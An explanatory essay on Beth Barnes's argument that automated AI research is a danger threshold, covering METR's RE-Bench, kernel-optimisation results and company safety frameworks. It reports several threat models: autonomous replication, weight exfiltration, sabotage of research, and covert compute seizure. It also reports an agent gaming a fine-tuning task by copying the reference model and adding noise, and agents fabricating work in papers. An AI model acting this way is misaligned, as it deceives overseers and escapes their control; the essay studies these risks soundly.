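# Beth Barnes on automated AI research as a danger threshold

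## Why Barnes treats automated AI research as a danger point

Beth Barnes is an AI safety researcher and the founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems have abilities that could make them dangerous. One of the abilities that has concerned her most is AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Barnes argues that automating AI R&D, so that AI systems do most or all of the work people did, would be a central danger point because progress could then outpace people's ability to oversee it. Part of the worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

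Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, where her projects included experiments on debate, a method in which copies of a model argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. She told Daniel Filan (2024), in his podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. Her work there grew into a team called ARC Evals, which had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In December 2023 the team became an independent organisation called METR. Barnes moved to head of research in April 2024 and was chief executive by 2025.

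METR's tests start from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. Evaluators work out which activities that harm would involve and turn them into tasks that a model can attempt on a computer. They mostly test agents, which are language models set up to act over many steps, for example by running code and reading the results. They want to learn whether a system has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Ordinary AI benchmarks often aren't designed around a particular danger, and Barnes is wary of inferring real-world ability from a high score. She gives the example of a medical exam, which is a fairly good guide to how well a person will practise as a doctor but a much poorer guide for a model.

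### From autonomous replication to AI R&D

The team's first main concern was autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to obtain resources, run copies of itself and avoid shutdown. They asked what a model would have to do to find computing power for itself, including by paying criminal groups for servers while a government tried to stop it. GPT-4, which they tested before its release in 2023, was far from able to do this. It handled web pages badly, so a person described pages to it and clicked buttons on request, but it then failed at something else. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the task), so the result was less firm than Barnes would have liked.

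Barnes was looking for the earliest point at which a model could do great damage without depending on particular people, though she did not think most of the risk lay in replication. A model that can gather resources, keep notes and coordinate its copies needs less skill to be dangerous than one confined to separate conversations, so she expected unconstrained systems to become dangerous first.

In May 2024 METR advertised for machine-learning engineers to join a new project on AI R&D evaluations. In July Barnes told Filan that the organisation was "thinking a lot about AI R&D". Her reason was that a model able to speed up AI research substantially could soon make any other danger possible. If the developer's security was poor, someone could steal the model and use it in the same way.

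Barnes called it a "type error" to list AI R&D among the threat models, because faster research harms nobody by itself. Not all her colleagues shared this reservation. She thinks AI R&D belongs in the safety buffer, the margin a developer leaves between the point where it stops to prepare and the point where real harm becomes possible. The more AI can accelerate AI research, the wider that margin has to be.

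METR continued to study replication. In November 2024, it released RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts at AI research, and published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Barnes co-wrote. In Barnes's account, replication and skill at AI R&D reinforce each other, because replication would get a model the computers and skill at AI R&D would let it use them to become more capable.

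### Fast progress behind closed doors

Barnes gave a fuller version of her argument on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. The interview came out in June 2025, but she recorded it early that year, before METR's March paper on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. She told the host, Rob Wiblin, that automated AI R&D is "approximately sufficient and approximately necessary" for really dangerous things to happen.

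In the scenario behind the sufficiency claim, AI systems take over much of a company's research and progress speeds up. The company has a strong incentive to hand over more and more of the work, and as it does, its staff lose track of what data the systems are producing and of what is going on generally. Nobody outside the company is watching either. The company can then reach very high levels of AI capability before anyone is equipped to deal with them.

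Barnes had evidence for the first step, that AI can do useful research. METR had extended KernelBench, which tests how well models write kernels, the low-level programs that run AI calculations on chips. Published scores suggested that models could speed up such code by 1 to 5%, which is close to useless. After one METR researcher spent four weeks improving the set-up, models could roughly double the speed. Barnes put the cost of using the models at about $30, compared with hundreds of dollars for a person's time.

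Kernels suit a machine because a program can check the result automatically. Much research can't be checked this way, and Barnes granted that models might do worse where the work is more entangled or demands higher reliability. But she expected these difficulties to be less of an obstacle than sceptics do. Automatic tests cover a good deal of software engineering, and faster progress on that work alone might speed up research a lot. She also suspected that much scientific insight comes from noticing that a method from one paper fits a problem in another, and models have read nearly all the papers. In one METR task, which asked for the best training settings at a scale too costly to test, models did not always do well overall but were much better than people at guessing roughly the right number. Barnes said she did not hold this view very strongly, and a single task is weak evidence for it.

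The premise that nobody is watching describes how companies operated in early 2025, but it is less true now because outsiders can see more. METR staff have since spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, in exercises METR published in March and October 2026, and they found new weaknesses at both companies. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk from automated R&D. Its findings suggest that the companies still miss some of what their own agents do.

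### Whether computing power would hold progress back

The step from automated labour to very fast progress is less secure. Wiblin put to Barnes a listener's objection that a company might automate its research labour, get underwhelming results, and discover that computing power had been the main limit. AI research depends on experiments, which need chips, so a company with a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

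Barnes conceded a good part of this to 80,000 Hours. Computing power is a key bottleneck already, she said, and automation tightens it, because the same chips determine how many automated researchers a company can run. Her reply was that labour can make a fixed stock of chips go further:

- **Faster code.** If better kernels let an experiment finish in half the time, the company has in effect doubled its chips. Engineers who are very good at this are rare and expensive.
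- **Better data and training environments.** Models learn by trial and error in practice tasks, and richer tasks with quick feedback would get more out of each training run. Building them takes a great deal of labour.
- **Closer supervision of experiments.** Someone watching each run could stop the unpromising ones early and give the chips to something else.

Much of this work is not worth doing at a researcher's salary and speed, but would be if labour were cheap and fast. Barnes asked why companies had not already made these gains if they were available, and tentatively answered that the work is hard to coordinate. She expected the next bottleneck to be setting up the infrastructure and checking the quality of the automated workers' output. Wiblin added that the companies' computing power was growing by multiples every year, far faster than the number of researchers, so even progress limited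 by chips alone might be quick.

For these reasons, extra labour would probably help, but it is unclear how much. Once a company has doubled the speed of a piece of code, the next doubling has to come from somewhere else, probably with more effort. Neither Barnes nor Wiblin estimated the total gain, and Wiblin conceded that improvement might get harder so quickly that the loop peters out.

But Barnes's argument does not depend on a runaway loop. She thinks she can roughly see a path to systems well beyond human ability by applying the intermediate abilities she expects, without any "mysterious intelligence explosion". The sufficiency claim requires only that progress outpace safeguards and oversight, and where oversight is weak, even a modest speedup may be enough.

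### A model that can fill its own gaps

The necessity claim is about the first AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, which Barnes expects will probably lack some of the abilities they would need to take over at first. Such a system might, as Wiblin put it, have eight of the ten abilities it needs. If it is good at AI R&D and can get hold of some computing power and other resources, it can improve itself until it has the other two. A system that is not good at AI R&D would have to start with all ten.

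This makes AI R&D necessary only on the earliest route to one kind of disaster, a weaker claim than "necessary" usually implies. A far more capable system could be dangerous without ever doing AI research, and so could a narrow one used by people. Barnes had told Filan the year before that a specialised model, something in the direction of AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins), might help someone make a much worse bioweapon, and that METR was not covering this at all. Barnes's qualifier "approximately" has to cover these cases. Barnes also assumes, without arguing for it, that a model could acquire the missing abilities through research, with whatever computing power it had managed to obtain.

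If she is right, other tests of dangerous abilities lose much of their value. When evaluators report that a model cannot help build a bioweapon, they mean that it failed after a serious effort to get its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. That result is good only until somebody tries much harder. Barnes told Filan that the finding could stop holding if a model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself did the evaluators' work, trying one approach after another and checking the results on a scale they could not match. The model could then gain abilities it lacked when they tested it. The KernelBench result gives some idea of how large such gains can be, since one person turned a near-total failure into a useful ability in only four weeks.

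### Checks before training and internal use

AI companies have mostly emphasized testing models shortly before releasing them to the public. But a system that automates research works inside the company and may never be released. Barnes imagined such a system quietly taking over some of the company's computers and using them to run "its own little intelligence explosion", disguised as something else.

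METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that agents used inside an AI company might sabotage further AI research, copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's hardware, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training. METR wanted developers whose AI could automate AI R&D to take strong security measures early, just as researchers who handle dangerous pathogens must do long before anyone uses their results.

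Barnes outlined to 80,000 Hours a procedure that begins before the training run. A company would take its most capable existing models, estimate how far they are from each threshold, and ask when each safeguard will be ready. It would then decide how big a step to take. It might use three times as much computing power as last time instead of ten, test the result and then continue. She thought companies might accept this more readily than a demand to delete a finished model, because medium-sized runs also teach them how to do the large one efficiently.

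Barnes worries a good deal about sunk cost. Wiblin put the cost of a leading model at the time at around $100 million or more, and a company that has spent that much will want to use the model, at least internally. Someone can also steal the model as soon as it exists. Barnes compared the pressure to use an expensive model with what the physicist Leo Szilard met in 1945, when he tried to talk an incoming member of President Truman's cabinet out of bombing Japan. By her account, the official asked what they would tell Congress they had spent all that money on.

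She also suggested, with less confidence, that testing before release could even do harm. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it, and releasing the model lets outside experts find out what it can do. If testing delays the release while the company keeps building in private, its newest models get further ahead of those that outsiders have examined. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

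### How soon, and how much risk is too much

Barnes suggested that the process would be starting when models contribute 90% of the research effort and people contribute the rest. Wiblin said he had been assuming a software-driven intelligence explosion within seven years, and that two would not surprise him. Barnes called those numbers very reasonable. She later agreed that two years, which from early 2025 means early 2027, would not be surprising, and said that a 1% chance within six to nine months seemed "pretty plausible". Wiblin proposed the seven-year and two-year figures, and Barnes did not derive them from a model of how research works.

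Barnes pointed to a trend in METR's then unpublished work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. She estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about two hours and that this was doubling roughly every six months, though the doubling time ranged from three months to a year depending on the method. *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025), 80,000 Hours' announcement of the interview, instead gave a time horizon of one hour and a doubling time of seven months.

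On a simple extrapolation from Barnes's numbers, models would go from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in ten doublings, or five years at her central rate. That fits her remark that in seven years models should manage the equivalent of a year's labour by someone expert in everything. Two years at the central rate allows only four doublings, to 32 hours, or about four working days. Even the fastest rate in her range gives about 500 hours, or three months. Anyone who takes the two-year figure seriously must expect growth well above the central trend, or believe that systems able to work alone for a few days could already supply nine-tenths of the research effort. Barnes did not say which she had in mind.

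Barnes added caveats to both the two-hour figure and the doubling time. Tasks that a computer can score may be unusually easy for models, so 15 minutes on the test might correspond to about five minutes of ordinary work. Models might also remain unreliable in ways that are hard to fix.

Barnes thinks these doubts are no reason to relax, because she asks whether anyone can be very confident that it will *not* happen. She gave the example of a 1% chance of an AI takeover, with a 10% chance that a takeover would cause human extinction. The combined risk is one in a thousand, or about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion, before counting future generations. She expects people in general to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth a risk of 1% or more of destroying civilisation. When she and her colleagues began designing safety policies for AI companies,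 they had in mind a total risk below 1%, and probably below 0.1% for any one deployment. By 2025 she thought the world was not on course for risks anywhere near that low. She put the chance of things going broadly well at about 50/50, though the bad outcomes she counted included gradual decline as well as outright catastrophe.

The 1% and 10% figures are illustrative, and Barnes is guessing at other people's values when she expects the public to agree. In making the comparison, she also assumes that going slower would lower the risk. She accepted that there are arguments for trading some safety for speed, such as those from people who fear misuse by authoritarian regimes. They think delay is also risky and would want a percentage for that risk as well.

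When Wiblin floated the idea of a government ban on using AI to improve AI, Barnes said she did not love AI R&D "as a thing to draw a line on", because it is hard to separate from ordinary coding tools and is not itself the final harm. She preferred rules that require a developer to have a given safeguard in place once its system reaches a given level of ability. People who disagree about how soon AI will reach that level can still accept such rules. She also wanted to save any pause for late in the process, when AI systems can contribute most to safety research but are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Both ideas depend on being able to tell how good a system has become at AI R&D, which METR's engineers had set out to measure in 2024.

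## RE-Bench: comparing AI agents with human experts

Barnes wanted a test on which a higher score would mean a more dangerous model. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, an October talk, Barnes (2024) said that developers should be able to judge from a score how worried to be and whether they need stronger safeguards. Points on the scale should be "evenly spaced", so that METR could say how big the latest jump was and how many more jumps of that size would reach a threshold. The tasks should resemble real work and be varied enough that a model couldn't do well through one narrow skill. People also had to attempt the same tasks, because otherwise nobody would know how to interpret a score.

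In July 2024 she had told Filan that one example of a warning line would be a model that could improve inference efficiency (how little computing power a trained model needs to run) by as much as a top research engineer could in a day. She thought such a model would require very serious precautions. But METR first had to know what a top engineer can do in a day, which is hard to establish. A research engineer from Anthropic who tried such a task scored nothing because he or she spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work instead of making the easy improvements first.

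Barnes thought the most realistic test would be a project that takes weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in model use. METR needed a shorter, cheaper test that would still give evidence about such projects, so for RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) it chose tasks that experts would work on for eight hours.

### Seven tasks and a common scale

METR researcher Neev Parikh explained the design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People and agents start from the same point, with a computer, internet access and a working but mediocre solution. They have to improve a number, such as a running time or an error rate, and can check their score as they go. METR chose tasks on which a competent person can make some progress quickly but even an expert is unlikely to reach the limit in eight hours.

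| Task | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|
| Kernel | Make a low-level program for AI chips run faster |
| Fine-tuning script | Cut the script's running time without changing the model it produces |
| Scaling law | Predict the best settings for a model larger than any the participant may train |
| Restricted language model | Build a language model without several standard operations |
| Scrambled embeddings | Repair a model in which someone has shuffled the numbers that represent each word |
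| Question answering | Train GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to give better answers |
| Programming contests | Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the language Rust |

Some of these are odd on purpose, so that a model can't succeed by repeating a tutorial it has read. The restricted language model is a masked one, which fills in words that someone has hidden in a text, and the participant must build it without division or exponentiation. The usual design depends on both. To work out how much each word should influence another, a standard model gives every word a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

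weight of word *i* = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Layer normalisation, a routine step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size, needs division too. So the participant has to understand what each step is for and achieve the same effect some other way. For instance, they could set negative scores to zero instead of exponentiating, and multiply by a small fixed number instead of dividing by the total. The participant then trains the model, checks how well it predicts the hidden words, and tries again. Parikh admitted that no researcher is likely to face this restriction. METR wanted to find out what an agent could do without the standard tricks.

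To compare results across tasks, METR puts them on one scale. The starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution by the task's author gets 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

As an invented example, suppose the starting solution for the programming-contest task solves 5% of the problems and the reference solution solves 25%. An agent that solves 15% scores (15 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.5, and an expert who solves 30% scores 1.25. Scoring 1 is hard because the reference solutions typically took their authors a few days to a week.

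This scale isn't evenly spaced the way Barnes wanted. Parikh agreed that the first gains are much easier than later ones, so doubling a score takes more than twice the skill. METR could get closer to her aim by translating scores into human time, for example by saying that a model does as well as an expert does in four hours.

METR recruited its experts from its professional contacts, graduate students at top universities and applicants for its engineering jobs. It matched them to tasks based on their background, and most did only one. The best results generally came from METR's contacts, some of whom had worked at leading AI companies. Parikh thought that the best people in the world might do substantially better, in which case agents would rank lower. But the experts could use AI tools. METR's later paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that this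 may have raised the human scores, so the comparison may understate how agents would rank against people working unaided.

### What agents and experts scored in 2024

By the time of Barnes's October talk, METR had collected about 44 days of expert work. She showed two versions of the results, one chosen to reassure the audience and the other to scare it. In the reassuring version, the experts started slowly but kept improving, and seemed likely to improve further with more time. The agent, which ran on an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, levelled off at a much lower score.

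For the other graph, Barnes used a newer version of the same model and split its eight hours into separate 30-minute attempts, each starting from scratch, instead of one long run. METR counted only the best attempt, a method called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. This raised the agent's score sharply and accounted for more of the improvement than the newer model did. When each agent had a single long run, the two versions did about equally well.

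Parikh said that people made little progress in the first two hours because they were reading and learning about the problem. Agents wrote and ran some code within minutes, but often got stuck repeating an approach that had failed. Barnes suspected that the record of a mistake disrupts a model's later steps, so starting again works better than carrying on.

Whether agents or experts score higher therefore depends heavily on the time allowed. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the Stanford institute's annual AI Index, reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but half as high with 32. These ratios can mislead, because the experts were just finishing their preparation at about two hours and none of them worked for 32. For the experts' 32-hour score, METR drew four experts' eight-hour results at random, took the best, and averaged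 over many draws. It treated agents the same way, so an agent's 32-hour score could be based on the best of 64 half-hour attempts.

Eight hours is a fairer basis for comparison, because METR asked its experts to work for that long. At eight hours, agents ranked somewhere between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts. With 64 hours, the best agents averaged about 0.6, close to what people scored in eight, but they used far more chip time. An average eight-hour agent run cost $123 in model use, about a fifteenth of what METR paid an expert.

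One clear exception was the kernel task, where OpenAI's o1-preview produced a better solution than any of the human experts. A METR researcher later beat that solution by combining ideas from several participants.

### What best-of-k can show

Best-of-k works because the quality of a model's attempts varies widely. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the best 1% of attempts are far better than the median one. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one from that top 1% in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who stops after two tries will usually not see one.

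But somebody has to recognise the good attempt, and all the failures have to be tolerable. RE-Bench makes both easy because participants can see their score, and METR can wipe the computer and start again without harming anything else. Much real research has no such score. An experiment may tie up chips that other people need, and an unnoticed error can spoil months of later work. Parikh made the related point that whoever uses the best of 64 attempts also has to pay for the other 63.

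Barnes was unsure how much weight to give best-of-k, and thought it depended on the danger in question. An AI system trying to survive on its own would need to be very reliable, because it could not count on a second chance. In AI R&D, the company's staff can arrange the work so that mistakes do little harm, and might get a large boost even from models that "quite often just destroy things". They could have a model write tests for its own work, or discard the worst attempts automatically and look through the rest.

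This makes best-of-k more informative about automated AI R&D than about autonomous replication. It gives a reasonable idea of what agents can do on the part of research that people can package this way. We can't learn from RE-Bench how large that part is, because METR chose tasks that already came with a score. Parikh also noted that there were only seven tasks.

### High scores without the work

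METR had to check how agents got their scores as well as how high the scores were. In the fine-tuning task, participants have to make a training script run faster while still producing nearly the same model. One agent skipped the training, copied the reference model that METR had supplied for comparison, and made small random changes to some of the weights to simulate the effect of training. The script ran very fast, and the resulting model passed the numerical test for similarity.

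METR had not prompted the agent to deceive anyone. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, thought the random changes looked like an attempt to cover its tracks. Parikh called it cheating, but thought it might partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task's purpose. Either way, a person who read the agent's record could see that it hadn't done the work, and Barnes cited the case as a reason to always read these records.

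The problem got worse with later models. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR later found agents cheating in almost 100% of attempts at this task, with OpenAI's o3 among the models that cheated most. Best-of-k makes cheating a bigger problem, because picking the highest score favours attempts that got around the rules. A developer that relied on the score alone could conclude that a model was excellent at speeding up training when it had only learned how the test worked.

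### Elicitation and the KernelBench follow-up

Scores can also be too low. An audience member asked Barnes how METR could tell whether a model fell below a threshold because it lacked the ability or because the testers had failed to get its best performance. "Basically we can't," she replied. METR could at least fix obvious failures, such as a model refusing a task or submitting an answer far too early. It could also measure how much extra effort had improved earlier models and leave a margin of that size. She accepted that a skilled team with a really good idea might still get much more out of a model than METR had.

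Barnes also thought testers tended to spend too little on running models. A day of an expert's time costs thousands of dollars, yet people expect to run a model for almost nothing. She told 80,000 Hours that it is better to learn early that a model can do a job at high cost, and then watch the cost fall, than to discover the ability once the model is 100 times cheaper than a person.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gives the details of the kernel-writing result that she cited in the same interview. METR removed 45 flawed problems from KernelBench and added 14 based on more recent AI systems. It calculated the speedup on each problem by dividing the original running time by that of the best program the agents wrote, counting the speedup as 1 if none was faster. It then took the geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, by which speedups of 1 and 4 average to 2.

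The best published attempts by three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, gave an average speedup of 1.05. METR built an agent that ran eight attempts at a time, tested the resulting programs, and started new attempts from the more promising ones. It made up to 300 attempts per problem and spent up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original tests. With the same three models, the speedup rose to 1.81. Adding the newly released o3-mini brought it to 2.01. So most of the improvement Barnes described came from better elicitation, and a smaller part from a newer model. Scores were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts.

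METR also trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions, which closed almost all of its gap with o3-mini on the 14 new problems. The sample is small, but the result fits a prediction Barnes had made in her October talk. She expected that where a computer can score the work, developers would train each model on its own best attempts until a single run did as well as best-of-k does now.

Doubling the speed doesn't mean the agents matched professional kernel engineers, because they were improving simple, unoptimised code on a single chip and no human experts attempted the same problems. They also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel by leading specialists, to new requirements. METR estimated that a leading company spends around five engineer-years on this kind of optimisation for each model design. The agents' main advantage was on jobs too small to justify hiring a specialist.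 By METR's estimate, o3-mini's optimisation would pay for itself once a program had run for about 27 hours on one high-end chip.

### How the 2024 scores have aged

At the end of her October talk, someone asked Barnes what score would frighten her. She said she felt "pretty fine" about models that fell below what a person can do in a day. She reasoned that a model that can't pursue a goal coherently for that long would be badly handicapped in any threat model, and she would probably say the same of models that couldn't do so for weeks. If a model scored very high, METR would first investigate whether it could generally do an expert's work or was just unusually good at these tasks.

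Models have now passed the one-day mark on METR's tasks with checkable answers. In December 2024, Parikh had said he wouldn't be very surprised if agents equalled the experts' eight-hour scores during 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, including Barnes, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI R&D, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. The 2024 percentiles therefore show where agents started, and what reassured Barnes then no longer applies unless the time limit is weeks.

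Newer benchmarks test parts of research that RE-Bench left out. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 requests from researchers' own projects, containing abandoned drafts and out-of-date files. The best of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol, met every requirement on 66.2% of the requests. Three of the weaker models would have passed about 69% if graded only on the requested output and general good practice. They passed between 28% and 40% when also graded on whether they respected earlier decisions and the existing files. RE-Bench could not have detected this weakness because it gives every participant a clean start.

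Agents do worse still when they have to take a project from idea to finished paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, suggested the directions and set the standard. None of the 135 papers met that standard, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave figures that didn't match its own records. GPT-6 Astra did best on the honesty check, passing with 11 of its 15 papers, but it also did the grading.

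## How AI companies wrote the threshold into their safety frameworks

Barnes's team proposed a general design for such rules in September 2023, shortly before it became METR. Each developer would publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP) stating how capable a model it could handle with its existing protections. The developer would test for early signs that a model was exceeding that limit, and would stop scaling up if better protections weren't ready. These policies are now generally known as safety frameworks, though companies use various names for them.

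Anthropic published its own policy a week before the proposal appeared. By February 2025, METR had listed frameworks from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, traces parts of later laws in California, New York and the European Union to these voluntary frameworks.

### Anthropic's shift from replication to research

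In its first policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. The policy's autonomy threshold concerned replication, and Anthropic tested for it with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had decided that the replication abilities it first chose did not call for the next level of safeguards. It kept them as a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Its reason was the risk of rapid advances "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". Barnes had made a similar point to Filan three months earlier.

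In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It would reach the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. At the lower level, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

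Within a year Anthropic was struggling to tell whether a model had reached even the lower level. In February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said ruling this out depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

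The promise to stop had given the 2023 design much of its force. Anthropic now promises to delay development at the AI R&D threshold in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon reach the threshold. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and it must then match their case. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

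### What counts as doubling the rate of progress

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be good enough to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI.
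- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because AI progress multiplies from year to year, this is a bigger change than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year:

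normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the difference, which would normally take three years.

The required increase in research labour is even greater, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to finding better algorithms. On that assumption, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress with the same chips takes about nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exact number depends heavily on her assumptions, but a company could make its researchers several times as productive and still fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

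Anthropic has clarified the definition twice. The February definition was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant overall progress. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow research enough to keep the overall rate flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It conceded that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

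From Barnes's point of view, the July decision leaves a gap, because a company could hand most of its research to AI systems and lose track of what they are doing without meeting the second test.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the choice of measure

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included a model able to do AI research by itself in the highest risk level for autonomy. In April 2025 the company made AI self-improvement a separate category. Google DeepMind included machine-learning R&D in its first framework in May 2024. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach these thresholds, which partly addresses Barnes's objection to checking models only before release.

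The table gives Anthropic's 2026 thresholds alongside the other two companies' 2025 versions, which they may have revised since.

| Framework | What counts as reaching the threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its researchers and engineers, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review |
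| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The effect equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind acceleration, September 2025 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
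| Google DeepMind automation, September 2025 | The model can do all the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost | Stricter security and a safety review |

If AI tools tripled a company's research labour, as if each researcher had gained two good engineers, they would pass OpenAI's "High" threshold. On Cotra's assumption, algorithmic progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of three). If computing power grew as before and contributed half of normal progress, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast, well short of Anthropic's doubling. The tools would also fail the replacement test if they still needed people to direct them.

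Anthropic's doubling threshold is closest to Barnes's concern that progress will move faster than oversight. It is also the hardest to check in time, because a trend is visible only after the research has happened, and someone then has to work out how much of it AI caused. Asking whether a model could replace a researcher avoids that delay but requires judging a job with many parts. A fixed set of tests, like Anthropic's original replication tasks, is easier to apply. But such tests become less useful as models improve, and Anthropic stopped specifying them in advance in 2024 partly because they might not cover new dangers.

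### How much of this came from Barnes and METR

METR's influence is clearest in the general design. Barnes has described working with colleagues on safety policies for AI companies, so Anthropic may not have come up with the idea alone, even though it published first. METR also supplied some of the measurements. Google DeepMind used METR's RE-Bench in 2025 to assess Gemini 2.5 against its R&D thresholds. METR (2026) assessed the AI R&D abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

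The evidence that Barnes influenced the AI R&D threshold itself is weaker. In its changelog, Anthropic gives reasons like hers but does not credit her or METR. OpenAI had added automated research to its framework five months before METR advertised for engineers to work on AI R&D evaluations. The idea that AI might speed up its own development is much older than any of these organisations, so the companies could easily have reached it without her.

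Barnes has since helped check how Anthropic applies its policy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses one part of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. METR's reviews of the sections on automated R&D test the threshold more directly.

### The February report and its staff survey

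In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D at "very low" for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative because models scored too well on them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

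METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Employees were also told in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

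Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that following up only with people who saw more risk could bias the result downwards. It was also sceptical because its own trials had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

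METR's other main objection was that Anthropic couldn't dismiss the danger by ruling out full automation. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace researchers completely, AI might still speed up progress dramatically. It could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research.

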